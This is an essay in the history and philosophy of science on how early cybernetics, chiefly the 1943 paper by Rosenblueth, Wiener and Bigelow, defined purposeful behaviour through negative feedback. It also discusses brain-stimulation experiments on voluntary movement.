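# Purpose in cybernetics: goal-directed behaviour without intention

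## Background: final causes, behaviourism and feedback machines

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The name dates from 1947, but the field's account of purpose appeared earlier, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which called active behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal. A cat chasing a mouse meets that condition, and so does a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, though nobody thinks the torpedo intends to sink a ship. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow was an engineer who worked with Wiener on a wartime gunnery project.

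The terms "intention" and "intentionality" both recur in arguments about the cybernetic definition of purpose. An intention is a mental state of aiming at something or having decided on it, as when a commuter intends to catch the 8.15 train. Intentionality is the wider property of being about something, whether or not that thing exists. A child's belief that Father Christmas lives at the North Pole has intentionality, even though the child is not aiming at anything by believing it.

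### Final causes and their fall from favour

In *Physics*, Aristotle held that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he sorted the possible answers into four kinds. One is the material a thing is made of, such as the bronze of a statue, and another is its form. A third is whatever brought a change about, as a father is the cause of his child; philosophers call this the efficient cause. The fourth, usually called the final cause, is the end, or "that for the sake of which" a thing is done. In Aristotle's example, a man walks about in order to be healthy. Drugs and surgical instruments fall under the same heading because people also use them for the sake of health.

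The example of a man walking for his health seems odd if "cause" means what makes an event happen. Health comes after the walk, if at all, and a state the man has not yet reached cannot make him walk. If he catches pneumonia on the way, there is no later health that could have caused the walk.

That is roughly why modern science gave up final causes. Von Glasersfeld, who thinks science threw out too much, traces the history in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains things by their ends, but it had become a term of abuse among hard-nosed scientists. The philosopher Ernest Nagel explained that they equate it with the belief that future events help to bring themselves about, which he called "a species of superstition". Bertrand Russell, whom von Glasersfeld also quotes, made a more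 modest complaint. One can ask of any event what purpose it served or what earlier circumstances produced it, and Russell did not see how anyone could have known in advance which question science ought to ask. Experience had shown that only asking about earlier circumstances led to scientific knowledge.

Aristotle may not have deserved this. According to von Glasersfeld, most scholars think "explanatory factor" is a better translation of his term than "cause", which came from the Latin versions. On that reading, the example of the walker is not a problem. Health explains why he is out walking, and what moves him can be something he already has, such as his experience that walks have done him good.

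Psychologists went further than physicists, dropping purpose from the subject where it seemed to belong most. Holt, in *Response and Cognition I*, observed in 1915 that many students of animal psychology were paying less and less attention to consciousness and had begun to call their field the science of behaviour. Behaviourists made this a programme and wanted psychology to study what an observer can record, chiefly stimuli and the responses to them. Von Glasersfeld blames B. F. Skinner above all for a climate in which "purpose" and "intention" became dirty words. He writes as an opponent of behaviourism, but he does identify a concrete problem. The Skinner box, the standard apparatus, counted how often an animal pressed a lever but didn't record how the animal got there or which paw it used. Gerd Sommerhoff, whom he cites, made the same point with a rat that has learned where the food is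 in a maze. If the maze is flooded, the rat swims to the food. Its muscles now move quite differently, and only its destination is the same. A psychologist who counts both performances as the same "response" has classified them by their goal without admitting it.

Rosenblueth and his two colleagues argued that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect. In their view, when scientists rejected such causes, they also stopped recognising that purpose matters. The three proposed to keep purpose and set aside questions of causality, and they based their model on a type of machine that engineers already understood well.

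### Negative feedback

A feedback device's effect on its surroundings alters what the device does next. In a household thermostat, for example, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the mechanism compares that reading with the temperature set on the dial, which control engineers call the reference value. The difference between the two is the error. If the room is too cold, the furnace comes on, and its heat raises the reading and reduces the error that started it.

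Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and someone opens a window in January. The reading falls to 18, the furnace runs until the room is back at 20, and then it stops. The furnace would have run in the same way if the room had cooled because clouds covered the sun or the insulation failed. The mechanism works without identifying the cause of the cold, because the correction depends only on the size and direction of the gap between the reading and the setting.

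The governor James Watt devised for steam engines in 1788 does the same thing without electrical parts. Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, describes two metal balls that whirl on either side of an upright shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and their movement narrows the steam valve; if it slows under a heavy load, gravity pulls them down and the valve opens. The swing of the balls measures the engine's speed, and the valve corrects it. The weight of the balls works against the outward pull of the spin, and the engine tends to keep the speed at which the two balance, so no separate part is needed to make the comparison.

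Both devices use negative feedback, which counteracts a deviation, whereas positive feedback increases it. When a microphone is too near its own loudspeaker, for example, it picks up the amplified sound, which is then amplified again until the loudspeaker howls. Cziko imagines a lavatory cistern with positive feedback, which would start filling once it already had too much water. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that engineers used the word "feed-back" for both kinds, but they themselves kept it for the negative kind, because positive feedback adds to a signal without correcting it.

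Feedback devices existed long before 1943. In the third century BC, Ktesibios of Alexandria used a feedback mechanism to keep the water level in a clock steady. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories was using negative feedback to build telephone amplifiers that could lie on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years and whose output hardly changed as their vacuum tubes aged. In *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that named the field, Wiener called James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms. He took "cybernetics" from the Greek for a steersman partly to honour Maxwell's article, because "governor" comes from the same Greek word through Latin.

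A governor also bears on the old worry that final causes would have to act from the future. When the engine slows, one can say that the valve opens in order to restore its proper speed, but the valve's position is set by the current position of the governor's balls. The valve changes the engine's speed, which in turn moves the balls, so the causes form a loop and none of them lies in the future.

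### The anti-aircraft predictor and the steady body

War research linked the study of governors to a general claim about purpose. On 20 September 1940, with Britain under constant air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research, hoping to be useful in "some corner of activity" (quoted in Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Wiener was soon working with Bigelow on a machine to help gunners hit aircraft.

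Aeroplanes of the period flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so the gunner had to aim at a point the plane had not yet reached. He could extend its course in a straight line, but this failed once the pilot began to zigzag under fire. Wiener thought the pilot's choices were limited, however. Too sharp a turn will make him black out and may break up the plane, his controls take time to act, and under fire he will probably fall back on the manoeuvres he was taught. The plane's past course therefore gives some information about its future course, and Wiener and Bigelow worked out which operation on the past course would minimise the average squared error of the forecast. Najafi and Galison (2003), in an interview also called *The Ontology of the Enemy*, show that much depended on what sort of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit.

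The predictor achieved little as a weapon. Wiener records that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, though the mathematics proved useful elsewhere. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success", but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

A pilot steered the target, and a human gun-pointer was usually part of the fire-control system, so Wiener and Bigelow had to describe human behaviour in terms that would fit a machine's equations. They came to think that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary activity. A ship's steering engine whose feedback is too abrupt swings the rudder past the mark, corrects, overshoots further the other way, and ends in wild oscillation. If people guide their hands by feedback, some patients should show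 the same fault. To test this, they asked Rosenblueth whether he knew of such a condition. He immediately recognised it as purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement.

Wiener called this "a most significant confirmation". The correct prediction did support the hypothesis, especially since he and Bigelow had asked without knowing the answer. Still, a similarity between two kinds of wobble does not show that nerves do what a steering engine does, and Wiener himself claimed only to have confirmed a view of "at least some" voluntary activity.

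Rosenblueth had worked at Harvard with the physiologist Walter Cannon, and *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a retrospective on these ideas, describes him as Cannon's chief collaborator. Cannon studied how the body keeps its internal conditions steady, which he called homeostasis. People sweat when they get too hot and shiver when they get too cold. Breathing changes to maintain the oxygen in the blood, and the heart and blood vessels adjust to maintain blood pressure. Cannon allowed that demands on the body might also shift the value it maintains, much as a householder resets a thermostat.

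This regulation happens without anyone deciding anything. Cziko points out that Cannon took little interest in the nerves that move the limbs, and that an explicit theory of self-regulation came only later, from engineers. The remaining step was to treat actions such as reaching for a glass as regulation too, with the controlled condition outside the body.

### Two forerunners

Others had compared machines and organisms a generation earlier. The psychologist Stevenson Smith published an article called "Regulation in Behavior" in 1914, and *Experiments in Educability*, the abstract of his doctoral thesis, treats the subject under the same heading. He lists a floating ball that stops a pump when the tank is full, and a pendulum that tilts an aeroplane's wing tip to right it after a gust. In his view, in both organisms and these devices, a deviation from stability becomes "the cause of its own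 remedy". He once mentions the purpose that such a process serves, but his own terms are "regulation" and "auto-adjustment", and he offers no theory of purpose. His idea of regulation is also very broad. It includes a boat that rolls upright again and a river that settles into a more stable channel, though neither has anything like a sensor or a dial.

Purpose had not vanished everywhere as a subject of study. *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, a 1917 article by the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, was part of an attempt to study it as an objective phenomenon. Perry described what he called complementary adjustment, in which a system's response makes up for whatever the environment does to it. He wrote this as E + R = C, where E is the action of the environment, R the response and C a constant result. A candle flame that returns to its shape after a gust of wind did not qualify, because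 the wind has merely stopped and the flame did nothing to offset it, but Perry accepted the thermostat and the governor as apparently genuine cases. He thought it irrelevant that people had designed the thermostat, since such a mechanism might equally have arisen in nature.

Perry saw no absolute ground for refusing to say that the automatic furnace had a purpose. He thought it would not be nonsense to call the temperature on the dial good and an open window bad, but he preferred to keep such terms for something narrower. The furnace lights because the temperature has fallen, not because lighting it will restore the temperature. For a response to occur because of its result, the result would have to determine whether the response occurs. Perry expected to find that only in adjustment that is "plastic or modifiable", not in automatic adjustment.

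## Purposeful behaviour as defined in 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose less strictly than Perry had. They counted a thing's behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal and the thing supplied its own energy. They reached this definition by dividing all behaviour into smaller and smaller classes, and much of what they meant by "purposeful" depends on what they put into the neighbouring classes.

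### Studying a thing from the outside

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" distinguishes two ways of studying an object. The behaviouristic method examines the object's output, which is any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output depends on its input, which is any outside event that modifies the object. The functional method examines how the object is built and organised inside, and its relations with its surroundings matter much less. Someone studying a thermostat behaviouristically would warm and cool the room and note when the furnace ran, while someone studying it functionally would take off the cover and trace the wiring. The term "functional" is confusing today because it now tends to suggest what a thing does, not how it is made.

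Wiener thought that behaviourist psychologists had made poor use of their own method. In a 1942 letter to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, he complained that "no behaviorist has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior" (quoted in Nahas 2025, *Organisms as Agents*). He had never seen an adequate analysis of the possible types of behaviour, whether in a rat or a machine, and the 1943 classification was an attempt to provide one.

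*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so any modification that an observer can detect from outside counts. The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that on this definition a still object "behaves" if the things around it move. For example, a lighthouse would be behaving whenever a ship sailed past. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew the word was too broad to be useful by itself, so they narrowed it with adjectives.

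### The classes of behaviour

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its output. It may have stored that energy earlier, as an animal does when it eats, but the input does not power the output directly. In passive behaviour, the energy comes from elsewhere. A thrown object gets all of its energy from the throw, and a soaring bird steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

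In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked for purpose only within active behaviour. A gull's flight back to its nest could therefore count as purposeful if it flapped its wings, but not if it soared there on an updraught. Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction in 1950. As Nahas notes, their revised scheme allowed for behaviour that is both passive and purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle.

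"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, and its example of a purposeless device is a roulette wheel. It also calls the purposeless class "random", but that word does not suit a clock, which the paper puts in the same class despite describing its performance as orderly.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. A snake may strike at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that a nerve impulse probably could not travel from the retina to the central nervous system and on to the muscles in time to alter the movement. They called such behaviour non-feedback, or non-teleological, and contrasted it with a machine built to run into a moving light, which steers throughout by the direction and intensity of the light it receives. They reserved the word "teleological" for this second kind. It works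 better than a single strike, particularly when the goal moves, though a poorly damped machine will overshoot and swing back and forth like the patients with purpose tremor.

Teleological behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat starting after a mouse, however, runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Prediction requires an animal or machine to distinguish at least two coordinates, time and one dimension of space, so its sense organs limit what it can predict. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow therefore classed the bloodhound's tracking as non-predictive, like the amoeba's, because the strength of a scent indicates distance but not time. Hearing and sight locate things more accurately and so permit better prediction.

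Predictions are ranked in orders, according to how many paths the behaving object has to foresee. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it predicts only the path of the mouse. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. By that count, the wartime gunner also made a second-order prediction, about the paths of the plane and the shell. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow assigned shooting with a sling or a bow to a higher order, but did not say which order or how they had counted. They thought it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage a third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. They cited no experiment for this, so it is best taken as a suggestion for research.

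Rosenblueth and colleagues chose each division to pick out one feature that interested them, leaving what they called "an amorphous remainder". They did not claim that nature is divided this way, and they could have sorted behaviour by whether it is continuous or by whether its output is proportional to its input. They preferred their scheme partly because it led up to prediction, which they hoped would yield a series of increasingly complex tests for organisms, and partly because it applied without change to machines and living things.

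### What "purposeful" means

Under the 1943 definition, behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is "a final condition" in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Neither definition refers to a mind. The torpedo's goal is to be in the same place as the ship at the same time, and the cat's goal is the same relation to the mouse.

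Taylor pointed out that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it. He took it in the everyday sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But any two objects stand in some spatial relation at every moment. The definition therefore depends on the words "definite" and "final", which require one particular relation at which the process ends. This describes a chase very well, but it less obviously describes a thermostat, which the 1943 paper never mentions. Keeping a room at 20 degrees has no last moment, and a steady temperature can only loosely be described as the thermostat's position relative to something else.

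The phrase "may be interpreted" is a bigger problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not say who should do the interpreting or by what rule, and a determined interpreter can find a goal almost anywhere. For example, the hands of a clock reach twelve at noon, which is a definite correlation in time with another event, so noon could be called their goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves conceded that the words might seem too vague for the distinction between purposeful and purposeless behaviour to be useful. They gave two reasons for keeping it. The first was that people are aware of their own voluntary activity, in which they took purpose to be a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. The second was based on a comparison of machines.

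### The clock, the gun and the torpedo

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow rejected as untenable the view that all machines are purposeful because somebody builds each of them for a reason. They granted that people design clocks with a purpose, but saw no specific final condition towards which a clock's movement strives. A marksman may have a definite target, but the same gun can be fired at random into the air, so reaching a goal is "not intrinsic to the performance of the gun". They considered a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, and wrote that the term "servomechanism" had been coined precisely for machines of this sort.

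"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not define "intrinsic", but its examples suggest a test, which is to move the target. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it. The gun keeps pointing where the gunner left it, and the clock runs as before whatever else moves. The torpedo's relation to its goal therefore appears in its inputs and outputs, and one can describe that relation without mentioning the people who launched it, whereas describing the gun as aimed at something requires mentioning the marksman. The test also fits the behaviouristic method, because nobody needs to open the torpedo to carry it out.

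Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that a roulette wheel was "designed precisely for purposelessness". Von Glasersfeld objected in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* that people design roulette tables to produce random numbers and would regard one that did not as a costly failure. He is right that the phrase is careless, but his objection does little to weaken their classification. They were sorting machines by how they perform, and had already allowed that a clock can be built for a purpose and still not behave purposefully.

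### Does purposeful behaviour need feedback?

Rosenblueth and colleagues divided purposeful behaviour into a class with feedback and a class without, but then wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". Taken strictly, that would leave the second class empty. The snake's strike would not be purposeful, and "purposeful" and "teleological" would apply to the same things.

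Their next sentence makes the weaker claim that, if an object is to attain a goal, some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" to direct the behaviour. Nahas uses this to remove the contradiction. On his reading, any purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal to start it, whereas in teleological behaviour feedback goes on adjusting the movement until the end. The snake must see the frog before it strikes, and where it strikes depends on where the frog was then, but it cannot adjust the strike once it has begun. The 1943 definition supports him, because it describes non-feedback behaviour as lacking signals that modify the activity "in the course of the behavior", not as lacking signals altogether.

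That is probably what they meant, but it does not fit all their examples. Along with the snake, they describe a machine set to run into a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. No signal from the goal ever reaches this machine. If the necessary signal could be the light seen by the person who aimed it, a gun would be purposeful too, since a marksman sees his target, and they had refused to call the gun purposeful. It would be more consistent to class the machine with the gun. Purposeful behaviour would then require that the object itself receives some signal from its goal, and teleological behaviour that it keeps receiving signals while it acts.

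The thrown stone is also hard to fit into the 1943 scheme, which allows prediction only within feedback behaviour, because no signal from the target can alter the stone's path after release. The example fits the paper's classification only if the behaviour includes the moments before release, when the thrower is following the target and adjusting his arm. By the same reasoning, the snake's behaviour might include the time it spends watching the frog and turning its head, and then it would involve feedback too. So whether an action is teleological can depend on when the observer takes it to begin, and the 1943 paper gives no rule for deciding that.

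Even on the weaker reading, "negative feedback" is the wrong name for what all purposeful behaviour requires. The snake cannot use the result of its strike to correct the strike, because the strike is over before the snake can register the result. The snake needs information about the frog, and negative feedback is one way of using such information.

### A vague definition worth keeping

Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but said that the concept of purpose was useful and that scientists should keep it. An operational definition specifies what an investigator should do to find out whether a term applies. Their phrase "may be interpreted as directed to a goal" does not do that, since two investigators could watch the same animal, interpret its behaviour differently and have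 no agreed way to decide who was right.

Usefulness is a fair reason for keeping a vague concept, at least for a time. A biologist who could not distinguish a cat chasing a mouse from a cat falling off a wall would be worse off, however hard the distinction is to state. But usefulness does not improve the definition, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked for precision in a narrower term, "teleological". They restricted it to behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's state at any time and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", and wrote that this restriction made the term more precise.

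When purposeful behaviour is controlled by feedback, an investigator can test a claim about its goal. They can push a torpedo off course, or move the ship it is following, and measure whether the gap closes again. The word "interpreted" remains in the definition because the investigator must choose a final state before measuring the gap, but the test can show that this choice was wrong. If someone supposes that the torpedo is heading for a lighthouse when it is following a ship, its distance to the lighthouse will not keep shrinking after each disturbance. Purposeful behaviour without feedback has no corrections to check, so the definition remains vague in those cases.

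### Causes and determinism

The 1943 definition does not require a cause that comes after its effect, the idea that had discredited teleology. Under this definition, a goal is a condition in which the behaviour would end, whether or not that condition is ever reached. A torpedo that runs out of fuel a hundred metres short of the ship has still behaved purposefully for its whole run.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposefulness in their sense is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". This is odd, because they had just explained a machine's movements by the light that falls on it. Nahas calls the claim unnecessarily radical and considers several readings. They may have been contrasting ordinary chains of causes with the loop in a feedback device, but they made the claim about all purposeful behaviour, including the snake's strike, which has no loop. Nahas finds it more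 plausible that they meant that talk of purpose describes behaviour without explaining it. He prefers a third reading, on which causes belong to the functional study of a thing's insides and purposes to the behaviouristic study of what it does. On this reading, asking how a goal causes a movement mixes up the two methods.

He relies on their closing remark that causality implies a "one-way, relatively irreversible functional relationship", whereas teleology is concerned with behaviour. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence. As a mathematician, Wiener could have been using "functional relationship" in its mathematical sense, for the way one quantity depends on another, and then the remark would have nothing to do with the functional method. They also said that a proper discussion of causality lay beyond the scope of their essay.

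Determinism is the view that earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and many people had supposed that anything with a purpose must be an exception to it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow replied that the opposite of teleology is non-teleology, not determinism. Both kinds of system are deterministic, they wrote, "when the behavior considered belongs to the realm where determinism applies". Even if the laws of mechanics fix the paths of a roulette ball and a torpedo equally completely, only the torpedo's path depends at each moment on its distance and direction from a goal. They did not say where the realm of determinism ends, and their definition does not require them to, since it concerns how an object's movements depend on its goal, not whether those movements could have been otherwise.

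### What the method leaves out

The three could put a cat and a torpedo in the same class because they ignored inner structure. Two years later, in a paper Nahas quotes, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. Pickering writes that the 1943 essay "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans", though it did so only to classify behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues insisted that functional study reveals deep differences. Organisms consist largely of colloids, with big, complicated protein molecules, while machines are mostly metal. Machines get their range and flexibility from speed, and organisms from having a great many parts. A television receiver of the time built up its picture by scanning at about 20 million per second, as if it had a retina with a single cone. The fastest nerve fibres carry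 only about a thousand impulses per second, but a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that whether scientists should always study machines and organisms by the same methods depends on whether one group has a unique quality that the other lacks. They reported that no such quality had appeared "so far". This is weaker support for using the same methods than it may seem, because the behaviouristic method excludes the study of internal organisation and so could miss a unique quality there.

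Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not always keep to their method of studying behaviour from outside. They classed the snake's strike as non-feedback behaviour because of the time a nerve impulse takes to travel from eye to muscle, which is a fact about the snake's internal workings. An observer could have reached the same result from outside by jerking the frog away in mid-strike and seeing whether the snake's head followed. They also relied on internal structure when they discussed prediction, saying that a machine for tracking a moving light needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret what the cell receives.

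The omission matters most for the question of intention. Suppose two torpedoes have identical casings, but one is steered by a target-seeking mechanism and the other by a pilot inside who means to sink the ship. If both turn whenever the ship turns and close the gap equally well, an observer who never opens the casings will put them in the same class, which is correct under the 1943 definition.

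## Awareness of voluntary activity as the basis of the concept

Rosenblueth and colleagues left a person's knowledge of their own aims out of their definition of purpose. A pilot inside a torpedo, for example, would know that he was trying to sink a ship, but nobody outside could observe that knowledge. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues relied on such knowledge when they defended the definition against the charge that it was vague. They wrote that the basis of the concept of purpose "is the awareness of 'voluntary activity'". A voluntary action is one that a person performs at will and experiences as their own doing.

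### Lifting a glass of water

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that people acting voluntarily select "a specific purpose, not a specific movement". In its example, people who decide to pick up a glass of water and drink do not order certain muscles to contract to a certain degree in a certain sequence. They "merely trip the purpose", much as one trips a switch, and the movement follows automatically.

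Most people would recognise this as a fair description of drinking. Hardly anyone can name the muscles that bend the elbow, and someone with a parcel under the right arm will use the left hand instead without feeling that they have made a new decision. A person can also keep a purpose when the movement fails. Patients with purpose tremor spill the water before they can drink it, but presumably they want it as much as anyone else does.

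Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact", not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They did not explain what sort of fact, but they probably meant that something in the person's nervous system determines the purpose of the movement. If so, when someone lifts a glass of water to drink, an onlooker who thinks they are about to water a plant is mistaken, even if that guess fits the first half of the movement.

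To support this, they contrasted voluntary movement with the limb movement an experimenter can produce by electrically stimulating the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface that sends signals towards the muscles. In their view, the experimenter sets off the outgoing pathways but "does not trip a purpose", and this was why physiologists had made so little progress in explaining voluntary movement. They cited no experiments, although by 1943 surgeons had been stimulating the brains of conscious patients for years.

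### What "basis" could mean

The sentence about awareness may only concern where the concept of purpose comes from. On this reading, people get the idea from acting voluntarily and then extend it to cats and torpedoes. Similarly, people got the idea of heat from things that felt warm, and physicists now speak of the temperature of stars. This reading fits the wording, since Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote of the basis of the *concept*, and it is consistent with calling a torpedo purposeful. But it is too weak for their argument. They were answering the charge of vagueness and wanted to show that recognising purpose is "unavoidable and useful". The origin of a concept does not show that it applies to anything, since people presumably got the idea of unlucky numbers from experience too.

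Their argument works better if awareness is evidence that purposes are real. Someone drinking a glass of water can't seriously doubt that they are trying to drink, so in at least one kind of behaviour purpose is more than an observer's interpretation. That would explain why they thought the recognition of purpose unavoidable, and why they went straight on to the "physiological fact". But awareness gives people evidence only about their own actions, so a separate argument is needed to show that the cat has purposes. The drinker is also aware of wanting the water but not of anything physiological, so it is a further claim that this wanting is a state of the nervous system.

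A much stronger claim would be that having a purpose just is being aware of pursuing something. A torpedo without awareness would then have no purpose, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues called target-seeking torpedoes intrinsically purposeful. They used "intrinsically" to deny that such a torpedo has purpose only in a borrowed sense, as a gun does when a marksman aims it. They also reported finding no qualitative difference between organisms and machines so far, which would be strange if they thought purpose was a form of awareness. The claim gives odd results for people as well, since a driver who changes down for a bend while arguing with a passenger may be unaware of doing it, but the gear change still has a purpose.

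The passage therefore makes most sense as a claim about the concept's origin followed by a claim about evidence, and both are compatible with the torpedo being unaware. It doesn't give a reason to think that the torpedo has the same thing the drinker is aware of having, though the example of the glass suggests one. The drinker and the torpedo both vary their movements while their ends stay the same. Anyone can check this likeness from outside, but someone could accept it and still hold that the drinker has something more.

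### Awareness and the behaviouristic method

Awareness is neither an input nor an output, so it falls outside the behaviouristic method. A behaviourist can record a drinker's remark that she was thirsty as an output, but Rosenblueth and colleagues instead wrote "we" and expected their readers to consult their own experience. The phrase "physiological fact" also goes beyond the method, since the state of a nervous system belongs to what they called functional study.

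One can defend Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow by separating the reasons for having a concept from the rules for applying it. A physicist can grant that the idea of temperature began with sensations and still measure temperature with a thermometer. Similarly, they appealed to awareness to justify keeping the word "purpose", but they never used it to classify anything. Their discussion of the cat, the snake and the torpedo doesn't depend on whether any of the three is aware.

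This defence works, but if awareness plays no part in applying the concept, it can't make the application any less vague. Two observers who disagree about whether a frog jumped towards a fly or away from a shadow won't be helped by knowing what it is like to reach for a glass. The appeal to awareness rebuts the sceptical claim that there is no purpose anywhere, but it leaves the phrase "may be interpreted" as vague as before.

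### Movement without a purpose

Physiologists could at least test the claim about the motor cortex, and the early evidence was mixed. In 1870, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig used brief electrical pulses and produced only twitches. Three years later, David Ferrier stimulated the motor cortex for longer and produced coordinated movements that looked "purposive".

Between 1928 and 1947, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues stimulated the brains of more than 400 patients during surgery for epilepsy, to find the regions that the surgeon should spare. The surface of the brain has no pain receptors, so patients could stay awake and describe what the resulting movements felt like. One patient, stimulated near the motor cortex, reported that "those fingers and my thumb gave a jump". Patients typically disowned such movements and attributed them to the surgeon. According to *From Freedom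 From to Freedom To*, a review of research on intentional action, stimulating the primary motor area can lead patients to feel that their movements are imposed on them from outside. In a late lecture, *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), Penfield said that in voluntary activity the mind "seems to direct brain action", though he thought scientists should reserve judgement about the ultimate nature of things.

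Rosenblueth and colleagues would have predicted this. But Penfield's patients knew that a surgeon was working on their brains, so they had an explanation for any movement they had not planned. Also, a patient's report of not feeling responsible for a movement does not show whether the movement was directed at a goal.

For *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) stimulated the motor and neighbouring premotor cortex of two monkeys for 500 milliseconds at a time, about as long as a monkey takes to reach for something. Most earlier experimenters had stimulated the motor cortex for less than 50 milliseconds and produced twitches. At one site, the longer stimulation made the monkey's hand close into a grip, turn towards its face and move to its mouth, which opened. This happened on every trial, wherever the hand had started. At 279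 of 324 sites (86 per cent), stimulation brought some part of the body to a repeatable final posture.

At one site, where the final posture included a partly bent elbow, they also recorded from the muscles of the upper arm. When the arm was straight, the current activated the biceps, which bends the elbow, and when the arm was fully bent, the same current activated the triceps, which straightens it. To this extent Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were wrong about the motor cortex, because an experimenter can trigger something there that resembles the drinker's choice, in which the end is fixed and the muscles used to reach it vary.

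The evoked movements were purposeful only in a limited sense, though. When Graziano and colleagues put an obstacle between the hand and the mouth, the hand hit it and stayed pressed against it until the current stopped. A monkey reaching for fruit would break off, take up the evoked posture, and reach for the fruit again once the stimulation ended. The experimenters retested six sites with the monkey under anaesthesia, and the movements were weaker and less consistent but still occurred. It is hard to see how the monkey's awareness or its own goals could have guided them.

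Other physiologists objected that long, strong currents spread through the cortex and override its normal working. Graziano and colleagues agreed that such stimulation is unnatural, but argued that chance was unlikely to produce movements that coordinated so many joints, had the smooth speed profile of an ordinary reach, and formed an orderly map of hand positions across the cortex. The dispute is mainly about what the motor cortex normally does and matters less for the question of purpose. Even if the current overrode the cortex's normal working, the arm converged on one posture from many starting points without the monkey aiming at it.

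Zschorlich and Köhling (2013), in *How Thoughts Give Rise to Action*, studied what happens when the subject does have an aim. They stimulated the brain through the skull with a magnetic coil held against the head, using pulses just strong enough to produce a movement. When the subject intended to move in a certain direction, that intention determined the direction and force of the movement. Without an intention, the same kind of pulse produced weak muscle activity with no particular direction.

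This is good support for calling purpose a physiological fact, since the intention was already affecting the motor system when the pulse arrived. It also supports the 1943 view of what stimulation leaves out, because the intention had to come from the person rather than the coil. But an intention to move one's hand in a certain direction is closer to what Rosenblueth and colleagues called a specific movement than to a purpose such as having a drink.

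### Wishes produced by an electrode

If purposes are physiological facts, stimulating the right part of the brain might produce one. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) came fairly close to doing this in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*. They placed electrodes on the inner surfaces of the brain's hemispheres in 13 patients with epilepsy, and stimulated 299 sites for up to five seconds each while the patients named pictures on cards. They got a response at 129 sites, usually a visible movement. At 15 sites, in four patients, the response was an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. One patient had an urge to move her right thumb and index finger. At another site she felt only a "need to do something with right hand". At six sites, three patients felt a movement that did not take place.

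Fried and colleagues found that a stronger current often produced an actual movement, though not always the one the patient had felt an urge to make. At one site, 4 milliamperes caused an urge to move the right leg inward, and 5 milliamperes rotated the right shoulder. At some sites where patients had felt an urge, raising the current produced no movement. So the urge was not simply the feeling of a particular movement starting.

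Fried and colleagues thought the urges suggested that the supplementary motor area is involved in "the intention invested in motor activity". Such urges seem uncommon. In a later series of 452 stimulations along the same inner surface, only two produced an urge without movement. Fried and colleagues thought earlier experimenters had missed the urges because they often occur only at currents just below those that make the limb move, and because patients who expect to see their limbs jump may not mention a mere feeling.

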